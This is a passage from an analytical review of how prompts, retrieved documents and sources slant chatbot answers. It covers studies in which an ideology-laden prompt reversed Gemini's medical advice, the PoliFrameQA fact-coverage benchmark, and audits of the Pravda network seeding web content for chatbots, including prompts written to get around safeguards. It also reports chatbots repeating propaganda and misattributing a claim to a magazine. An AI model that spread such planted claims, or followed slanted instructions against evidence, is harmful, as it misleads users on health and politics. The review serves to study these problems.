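The paper's most striking evidence is two Gemini answers about combining hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. With the plain prompt, Gemini wrote that the combination is "not considered an effective treatment for COVID-19". It explained why doctors had first been hopeful, reported that randomised trials had found no significant benefit, and listed risks to the heart and liver. It added that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend the drug outside clinical trials.

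Gemini's answer to the enhanced prompt stated that the combination "has shown promise in reducing the need for mechanical ventilation". It acknowledged that some studies conflict but concluded that the treatment can be effective. It did not mention risks or any health organisation.

A patient who read only the second answer could be badly misled. But Gemini wrote both answers without retrieval, so no article can have caused the difference. The enhanced prompt included a description of an ideology, a request for an answer in keeping with it, and a list of typical vocabulary. The second answer seems to work through the list for Disputed Treatments, mentioning mechanical ventilation, hospitalised patients, discharge, and admission to intensive care in one short paragraph.

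This shows that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can reverse its medical advice by briefly describing the slant they want. The slant here comes from the instructions rather than from training or retrieved text. Salari and colleagues suggest that retrieval would have stabilised the second answer's position by grounding it in evidence, but neither paper quotes an answer written with retrieval, so readers cannot judge how those answers treated the drug.

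### Does sampling temperature matter?

The follow-up, from July 2026, repeated the experiment at different sampling temperatures. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score *z*, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly the choice favours the highest scores:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a model outputs "effective" 60% of the time and "ineffective" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it would output "effective" about 69% of the time, and at 0.1 about 98%. A low temperature could therefore turn a slight preference into a nearly constant answer, so temperature might affect slant.

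The researchers tested the same four models and both kinds of prompt at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows semantic scores averaged from the paper's results for each model and pole.

| Temperature | Plain prompt, without retrieval | Plain prompt, with retrieval | Enhanced prompt, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| 0.3 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.771 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
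| 0.7 | 0.772 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.834 |

Salari and colleagues report that temperature has a significant effect on all three of their measures (p = 0.00018 for the semantic score), with the closest alignment at moderate temperatures. With retrieval, however, the averages in each column differ by less than 0.01 across temperatures, so adjusting the temperature would do almost nothing to reduce slant. Retrieval itself changes the averages by about 0.05 with the plain prompt at four of the five temperatures.

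The exception is a temperature of 0.3, where the score without retrieval jumps to 0.813 and then falls back. The researchers suggest that a little randomness may temporarily improve alignment. A mix-up in the data seems more likely, because three of the four models scored almost exactly the same at this temperature without retrieval as with it. Qwen's score for Broad Focus without retrieval, for example, was 0.749 at 0.1, 0.899 at 0.3 and 0.743 at 0.5, while its score with retrieval at 0.3 was 0.898. Only Gemini's scores show no such jump. The paper does not specify whether the significance test included answers written without retrieval. If it did, this anomaly could account for much of the reported effect.

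The follow-up also found that answers with retrieval were longer, averaging about 260 to 269 tokens with the enhanced prompt, compared with about 151 without retrieval. Longer answers have room for more of the articles' details and vocabulary, which may explain some of the extra similarity.

In another test, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini a pole's description, vocabulary and example texts but told it to stay strictly neutral and reflect none of them. Its answers became less similar to the articles, most of all in wording. The enhanced prompt gives the opposite instruction, and this result confirms that instructions affect the scores. It doesn't show whether the answers became more balanced, since a model can avoid an article's vocabulary and still repeat its conclusion.

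Qwen's answers were the most similar to the articles and GPT-4o-mini's the least. The researchers suggest that larger models know more and so depend less on retrieved text. But the largest Llama model that Kim and colleagues tested followed its documents closely. Four models from three companies are too few to settle whether size explains the difference, particularly as they differ in much more than size.

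The follow-up does not fix the original design. It used the same corpus and poles, and again compared answers with the poles' own articles, without a neutral control. Its third measure, a "hybrid" score, only joins the semantic and lexical vectors, so it has the weaknesses of both. The researchers acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough to judge ideology and that human evaluation may be necessary. They also published the word pairs and questions, which made the problem with the Research Ethics pole much easier to spot.

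The four models are also old. They belong to generations released between 2022 and 2024, and even the July paper did not add a newer one. Current models might more faithfully follow an instruction to use only the supplied articles, or they might be more likely to point out that those articles contradict the results of large trials. These tendencies would have opposite effects on the answers, and neither paper helps predict which would be stronger.

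## Which facts and explanations survive into the answer

One way to tell whether an answer takes a side is to list the facts or explanations it could have included, then check which ones it included and how prominently. This is more direct than using a similarity score, which can't show whether the answer takes a side.

### Favouring one cause without a false sentence

Suppose homelessness has risen in a city, and researchers have shown that rising rents and drug addiction both contributed. A chatbot can slant its explanation towards addiction using only true sentences. The simplest way is to leave out rents, and much of the slant in the economics answers used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 came from omissions like this. The chatbot can also mention both causes but put addiction first and give it more space. It can hedge only the claim about rents, as in "Many people have lost their homes because of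 addiction, and some campaigners argue that rents have played a part." Or it can present rents as background. "In a city with high rents, addiction has made more people homeless" makes rents sound like a fixed feature of the city and addiction like the thing that changed.

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some information and making it salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can include a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a judgement and a remedy. In American news during the Cold War, for example, the problem might be a civil war abroad, the cause communist rebels, the judgement that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy American support for the other side. The diagnosis narrows the choice of remedies, as in the two answers about the pay gap.

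Entman argued that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. He also criticised researchers who only count a text's positive and negative statements, since placement and repetition make some statements stand out far more than others. In his view, "scattered oppositional facts" do not make a text balanced, because they leave its dominant frame in place. But readers bring their own beliefs to a text, so its frame does not always persuade them.

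### Individual and structural explanations

Many political disagreements are about whether a social problem has individual causes, such as people's choices, abilities or behaviour, or structural ones, such as laws, markets and institutions. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) gives an example from news about mpox, a viral disease. One frame attributed unequal infection rates to social attitudes, poor access to healthcare and systemic inequality, and recommended health programmes for marginalised communities. Another attributed the outbreak to human behaviour and social networks, and recommended guidance for people at risk. Both explanations can be right, because one concerns who suffers most and the other concerns how the disease spreads.

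In a checklist for journalists, the journalism organisation Resolve Philly (2022) asks whether a story hides systemic causes behind personal responsibility. A language model's answer can also blame institutions for something that individuals could have avoided. Resolve Philly also warns against giving opposing views equal treatment regardless of proportion.

Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues, in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, note that general statements about a social group can encourage the belief that its features come from its inner nature. Attributing those features to outside circumstances can weaken this effect.

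### Scoring two answers

A fixed list of candidate explanations makes these choices measurable. Here are two invented answers to the question of why homelessness has risen in the imaginary city.

Answer A: "Rents have risen faster than wages, the city has built few homes, and the government has cut housing benefit. Addiction and mental illness may also have played a part."

Answer B: "Mental illness and addiction have left more people unable to keep a home. Rents have also risen faster than wages. Some campaigners blame cuts to housing benefit and a lack of new homes."

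The table shows where each explanation appears and whether the answer hedges it.

| Explanation | Type | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rising faster than wages | Structural | 1st | 3rd |
| Too few new homes | Structural | 2nd | 5th, hedged |
| Cuts to housing benefit | Structural | 3rd | 4th, hedged |
| Addiction | Individual | 4th, hedged | 2nd |
| Mental illness | Individual | 5th, hedged | 1st |
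| Family breakdown | Individual | Absent | Absent |

One simple way to combine order and hedging is

prominence = (1 / position) × *h*,

where *h* is 1 for an explanation stated plainly and ½ for a hedged one. An explanation that the answer doesn't mention scores zero. The next table shows the share of each answer's total score that goes to structural explanations.

| What the score includes | Answer A | Answer B |
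|---|---|---|
| Mention only | 60% | 60% |
| Mention and order | 80% | 34% |
| Mention, order and hedging | 89% | 27% |

Both answers mention the same five causes, so counting mentions shows no difference between them. Checking each answer against the fixed list also shows that both omit family breakdown, which comparing the answers only with each other would miss.

The weights are arbitrary, so a researcher should report mention, order and hedging separately as well as together. A cause presented as background needs its own code, because it may come first in a sentence without receiving any blame. Sorting the causes can also introduce errors. A coder might call mental illness structural if it rose because the city closed its clinics, and that would raise answer B's structural share from 27% to 76%. The list of causes can be slanted too, since splitting one housing problem into three causes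 gives housing more chances to add to the score. These choices matter less when the aim is to measure transfer, because the researcher applies the same list and rules to answers produced with slanted and neutral text.

### Few studies code the causes in models' answers

Few published studies score the causal explanations in models' free-text answers about social problems. One of the closest, *Talent or Luck?* (2025), examines whether models attribute people's successes and failures to internal causes, such as effort, or to external ones. It compares these attributions by gender, race, religion and nationality, but leaves open-ended explanations to future work.

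In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) coded the remedies in models' answers instead of the causes. They asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, or to poverty and homelessness, using 64 wordings and 50 attempts at each. Comparing base models with post-trained ones, they found that post-training made renewable energy much more common in the climate answers and social, political and economic change less common.

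In answers on poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning worker retraining were about 11 times as high in the post-trained models as in the base models. The odds were about 27 times as high for a universal basic income, but only about one-twentieth as high for landlord reform. Proposing retraining suggests that people lack skills, while proposing landlord reform suggests that the housing market is at fault. But a basic income is hardly an individual remedy, so the results do not show a simple move towards blaming individuals. The post-trained models in this comparison were also larger than the base models, and the prompts asked for a single sentence, which leaves little room for more than one or two ideas. Newer models may also favour different remedies. Post-training had made nuclear power less common in the open models' answers, but fast commercial models from early 2026 mentioned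 it much more often.

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly predict the direction of an effect. They used 878 published findings on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. Across 20 models, average accuracy was 70.3% when the finding matched the interventionist view and 59.8% when it matched the free-market view. Seventeen models were more accurate on the interventionist findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the free-market ones.

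Part of this gap may come from the mix of findings, because 507 matched the interventionist view and only 371 the free-market one. A model that made 140 mistakes in each direction would be wrong on 28% of the interventionist findings and 38% of the free-market ones, a 10-point gap even though its mistakes were evenly balanced. The models' actual mistakes leaned only slightly towards intervention, with interventionist mistakes exceeding free-market ones by an average of 2.3% of all mistakes for closed models and 7.3% for open ones.

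Other studies look at what models mention or hedge when they discuss people. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned race in 38% of its explanations about non-white people in a law dataset and 12% of those about white people, a difference the study links to disclaimers. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hedging varied by demographic group in five models. Zhu (2026) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 inconsistently hedged or refused general statements about groups, even well-documented ones such as women's greater risk of attack when walking alone at night. Zhu's case study covers only one old model, but such one-sided hedging could make structural explanations sound weaker than the evidence for them.

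Tools for larger studies already exist. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) trains a small model to extract pairs of causes and effects. Researchers could apply this model to chatbots' answers, but they would need to check the results by hand. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, reports that the language model it used to label headlines missed some instances of blame.

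### Counting facts with PoliFrameQA

PoliFrameQA, the benchmark that included the question about Dan Bishop's election, tracks whether individual facts from news articles appear in answers. Lai and colleagues started with 3,066 sets of articles from AllSides, a website that groups left, centre and right coverage of the same issue. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each set, and the researchers kept the 1,907 sets in which each article alone was enough to answer the question. The articles were short excerpts that averaged 87 words.

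GPT-4o-mini then answered each question three times, using one article each time. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 atomic facts, each a short statement that makes one checkable claim. The labelling had two stages:

1. **Shared or specific.** Software checked whether a reference answer from another side expressed the same fact. About 47,000 facts were shared, and the other 24,400 were specific to one side.
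2. **Neutral or biased.** For each side-specific fact, a detector estimated whether including it could sway readers, given what the other two sides had reported. It labelled about 5,200 biased and 19,200 neutral.

People found the sharing labels fairly easy. Two annotators agreed on 83.5% of 701 decisions, and the software matched their agreed labels 83.7% of the time. Bias was harder to judge. Five annotators labeled 594 facts, and on the facts that each of the five had marked either biased or neutral, any two annotators gave the same label about 73% of the time.

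Researchers often adjust such figures for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Lai and colleagues report a κ of 0.46, assuming that annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance. But about three-quarters of the labels were "neutral", so annotators choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time, which lowers κ to 0.29. The detector agreed with the majority of annotators somewhat better than a single annotator agreed with the others (0.45 versus 0.35). Lowering the detector's cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 would increase the number of facts counted as biased by about a third.

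The labels may miss some of the subtlest slant. All the annotators called "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" biased, but the slant in that sentence comes from loaded wording as much as from the choice of fact. The detector's instructions treat specific, verifiable details as usually neutral, so it could label a true detail as neutral even when the detail was chosen to make someone look bad, such as Fox News's point about candidates collecting email addresses.

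### Coverage and bias

To test a model, the researchers gave it the question and all three articles, then compared its answer with the labelled facts. They used three measures:

Coverage = neutral facts included in the answer / all neutral facts

BiasRatio = biased facts included in the answer / all facts in the answer

SBiasₖ = biased facts from side *k* included in the answer / all biased facts from side *k*.

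"Neutral facts" here means shared facts and neutral side-specific ones, with duplicates removed. Suppose the reference answers contain 20 neutral facts, two biased facts from the left and one from the right. An answer then gives 12 facts, of which 10 are among the neutral ones, one is a biased fact from the left and one appears in none of the reference answers. Its Coverage is 50%, its BiasRatio is about 8%, and its SBias is 50% for the left and zero for the right.

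The table shows the main results. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so the researchers left it out of their rankings.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
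| GPT-4o-mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |

The four ranked models included about half of the biased facts and roughly the same proportion of the neutral ones. They seem to have passed the slant on without filtering it out or strongly favouring it.

Lai and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that models consistently amplify biased facts from the right more than those from the centre. The gaps are 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval for each model's gap includes zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions, DeepSeek's gap changed from 11 points in favour of the right to 6 and 10 points in favour of the centre.

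The side that gains most also changes between model generations. The next table compares older and newer models on 500 of the questions.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 35.9% | 11.8% | 41.1% | 47.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 37.9% | 12.0% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
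| Qwen 2 7B (2024) | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 38.7% | 11.5% | 46.3% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | 37.3% | 9.0% | 54.3% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 37.8% | 10.0% | 55.1% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 35.0% | 10.0% | 50.8% | 65.1% | 63.5% |

In four of the six newer models, biased facts from the centre were the most likely to appear in answers. A finding that "language models amplify the right" would therefore have been out of date within one generation of models. Even these newer models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

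All six newer models reproduced biased facts from the left-leaning articles least, which is surprising given how often models lean left on questionnaires. For Qwen 3 32B, the gap between left and centre is 14 points, too large to dismiss as sampling error. But the prompt always presented the articles in the order left, centre, right, and a model that drew less on whatever it read first would produce the same pattern. Shuffling the articles would show whether their order or their politics caused the gap.

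Larger models did not do better. In the Qwen 2.5 family, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion weights raised SBias by 6 to 13 points, depending on the side, without raising Coverage. Newer models have lower Coverage partly because they give shorter answers and paraphrase more loosely, which makes facts harder to match.

### Why attempts to remove bias removed facts

Lai and colleagues tried to reduce the bias of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B. They used two kinds of prompt, a short request for neutrality and a longer one that explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance. They also trained the models to prefer the less biased of two answers, either directly (a method called DPO) or, for Llama only, with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

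Every method lowered both BiasRatio and Coverage. The short request reduced Qwen's BiasRatio from 10.0% to 6.7% and its Coverage from 54.0% to 42.8%. DPO reduced them much further, to 2.4% and 20.6%. The researchers conclude that the methods mostly shortened the answers. DPO favoured answers with fewer biased facts, which a model can easily produce by leaving out facts of every kind.

Their figures don't entirely fit this explanation. After DPO, Qwen's SBias rose from about 60% to between 64% and 69%, so its answers included more of the biased facts. If those answers had also become much shorter, the biased facts would have made up a larger share of them, and BiasRatio would have risen. There is a similar doubt about Llama 2. The researchers attribute its low BiasRatio to including few facts, but its answers averaged 125 words, the longest in the comparison with newer models, so other material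 may have diluted the biased facts. The results do show that the methods reduced the number of neutral facts in the answers without reliably filtering out the biased ones.

### When documents disagree

PoliFrameQA's articles mostly differ in emphasis. When documents contradict each other, a model may have to choose between them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examines what leads a model to favor one document over another. The study gave models yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one web passage supporting each answer. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

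Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more objective tone had little effect or made it less convincing. Starting a passage with a line stating that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. A publisher who copies the wording of common questions could therefore benefit both when the retriever ranks documents by similarity to the question and when the model reads them.

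The earlier finding about style came from 2023 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, which had to answer yes or no using only the supplied text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 newer open models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. It measured how much the probability of an answer changed when its source was named. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. All the facts were in plain tables to remove differences in style, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

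Repetition could reverse the preference for official sources. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a conflicting government table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single table provides more independent support without repetition, but it shifted the answers by only about 6 points. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. In one small model, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by almost 80%.

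In the GroupQA benchmark, cited in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct arguments for the other side. Language also mattered in *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), which found that models were better at ignoring an irrelevant document when it was not in English.

An answer that reports the disagreement does not have to choose a side, but it is still hard to score fairly. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how answers handle conflicting documents, currently treats a conspiracy website and an authoritative reference as equally reliable. Removing duplicates before the model reads the documents would prevent the simplest kind of repetition, but it would miss cases such as three news sites each rewriting the same press release.

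## How often chatbots with web search repeat slanted sources

According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network only repeats claims from Russian state media, officials and influencers, which it publishes in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the intended audience was probably language models and called the tactic LLM grooming.

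### The alarm over the Pravda network

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a prompt based on the assumption that the claim was true, and a prompt written to elicit misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. Six of the ten chatbots gave reasons when NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

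In international coverage of the audit, The Japan Times reported that the network was manipulating chatbots "to spew pro-Kremlin propaganda", and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard itself wrote about both retrieved data and training data, and at least one of its examples almost certainly involved retrieval. A chatbot said that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and it cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, which was too soon for a company to have released a model trained on that article.

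It is also unclear how many of the false answers came from Pravda sites. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them had no Pravda link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources, but others may have drawn on the sites Pravda copies from, where the same claims circulate.

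NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations at the same time as the audit. It therefore had a commercial interest in alarming results, although this does not make its counts wrong.

NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots' responses to false claims about many kinds of controversial news. In August 2025, chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to search the web for current events. If all the other answers were refutations, the share of refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the one from 18% to 35% among all questions.

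### Gaps in reliable coverage

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed data voids as a less sinister explanation for chatbots repeating propaganda. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little. If a chatbot searches for such a topic, a propaganda site may be among the few pages it finds, whether or not anyone meant to influence chatbots.

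In April 2025, the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 cast doubt on the claim in some way, but ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabricated story seem more credible than it is.

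The chatbots cited Pravda sites only when answering obscure questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and another five, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites. Three general questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, covered well-known claims that journalists had often debunked. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of topics.

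This is reasonable evidence that Pravda's influence is narrow, but it rests on very few questions. All 34 citations came from answers to five of the 13 questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. The chatbots usually repeated themselves when asked again, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The researchers also inferred that reliable coverage was scarce from how obscure the questions were, without measuring how much existed. Some questions shared names and details with Pravda stories, and a search system that ranks pages by similarity might have put those stories near the top even if better pages were available.

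Grooming and data voids can also work together. A flood of articles is unlikely to displace reliable coverage of a major event, but it can easily dominate a subject nobody else has written about. Citations that appear only on obscure topics are therefore consistent with either an accidental gap or a deliberate attempt to fill it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and do not seem to seek out neglected topics, though this concerns the network's intentions more than its effect.

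A chatbot can face a void of good reporting even when a human reader would find plenty. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers often charge for access or block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. State media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free and open. The think tank wants AI companies to give state-controlled outlets less weight, but that would not give chatbots access to the missing newspaper articles.

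### Thousands of questions instead of dozens

Greene and Shapiro's audit is by far the largest, and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put the questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

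Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, even when the questions were about narratives Russia was actively promoting. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but Greene and Shapiro found that they cited reliable news sources far more often.

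These results are encouraging, but "more than half the time" leaves room for a substantial minority of cases in which a model repeated the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it. A reader who knows little about the war could accept that view even if the answer doesn't endorse it.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, the preprint of the study, attribute the higher rates in earlier audits to small numbers of questions, opaque methods of choosing them, and a failure to account for variation between answers. The choice of questions is probably the most important factor. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it is as likely to make the rate too low as too high. Choosing claims because chatbots have already repeated them, or wording prompts to get around safeguards, pushes the rate up regardless of the number of questions.

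### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot that gives false answers to some questions may still be better than an ordinary web search, which most people would use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States with four search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to the chatbots and search engines in mid-July 2026.

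On average, the chatbots correctly debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. This result differs markedly from that of the 2025 Truth Social question, but two questions are too few to show that chatbots have improved. The shelling of a World Heritage Site is also likely to attract far more reporting than the supposed ban of an app that was never available, so the difference could be due as much to the coverage as to the chatbots.

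To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the false narrative, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the narrative uncritically. The chatbots failed less often. For the most part, they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them, so their advantage seems to come more from how they used their sources than from finding better ones. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

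The AI summaries that appear above search results failed completely more often than the ordinary links below them, although they still debunked most of the narratives overall. Google's summaries usually rejected the false story, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from at most 14 answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

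NPR's experiment also offers some support for the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

### Why the audits disagree

The four main audits differ in nearly every respect that could affect their results.

| Audit | Questions | Wording | What counts against the chatbot | Share of answers |
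|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 45 prompts about 15 false claims | Neutral, leading and malicious | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 about false claims, most of them obscure | Neutral | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 generated from propaganda and news | Generated by software | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
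| NPR | 30 about 15 false narratives | Half neutral, half leading | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

Wording alone could explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Suppose a chatbot repeated false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malicious ones. The overall rate would be 33% in an audit with equal numbers of each, but 10% in one with only neutral questions. NewsGuard's example prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", while Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The second wording makes it easier for the chatbot to say no. Both kinds are worth testing, because someone who has just read a false story may well ask why it happened.

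The audits also differ in how they score partly correct answers. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and noted only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk. NewsGuard's 2025 rules counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the answer included a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for grouping claims that chatbots flagged with claims they repeated, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph would miss a caveat as late as Meta AI's.

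The results of the two spring 2025 audits differ more on how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims than on how often they linked to its stories. About 12% of answers in NewsGuard's audit linked to Pravda stories, compared with 8% in Alyukov and colleagues'.

The products tested also differ. NewsGuard included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots, and NPR's results for Bing's summaries show that generalising from one Microsoft or Google product to another can be misleading. The results also go out of date quickly. NPR reports that the failed questions it shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

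These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive propaganda, because that depends on how often people ask about such topics and how they word their questions, which only the companies know. Greene and Shapiro's ordinary news questions come closest to real use, but software wrote them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

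### Accurate but partisan sources

These audits mainly cover false or foreign claims that someone has already identified. A chatbot that searches for a well-known falsehood can often find a fact-check, and it may also recognise the site that spread the story. Neither safeguard helps much with a campaign page or partisan newspaper article that contains only true statements. Repeating Fox News's detail about candidates collecting email addresses would not count against a chatbot in any of the four audits. Yet Yang and colleagues found that true but one-sided documents can shift answers considerably unless the system balances its evidence.

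*Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model's writing can be slanted even when it contains few falsehoods. It analysed how models wrote about the war in Ukraine, including their framing, emotional language and choice of place names. Each model had a leaning that persisted across prompts and that standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect.

Counting cited sources instead of false claims produces much more alarming figures. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of their answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Such a citation might support a false claim or simply show what a government has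 announced.

The same study found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed only on bias or sourcing. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. The 90% figure depends heavily on what the researchers considered biased or poorly sourced, and people disagree about those judgements much more than about factual errors.

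Chatbots can also draw on domestic political sources through search. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of how chatbots present the American parties' positions. The chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but the strongest references were explainers, from both news outlets and partisan sources such as party platforms and campaign websites. The models were more likely to reproduce a party's framing of an issue coherently when that framing was consistent across its campaign material, official records and media coverage. The study advised campaigns to publish clearer pages on specific issues to influence the answers.

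This advice is legal and inexpensive to follow, any party can use it, and the resulting pages need not contain any false statements. Like the Pravda network's method, it relies on supplying text that a chatbot will find when it searches. But a voter who asks what a candidate proposes needs the candidate's own account, so a chatbot that avoided campaign websites would answer badly. The problem arises when the chatbot presents the campaign's explanation of an issue as its own.

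### Retrieved slant and trained slant

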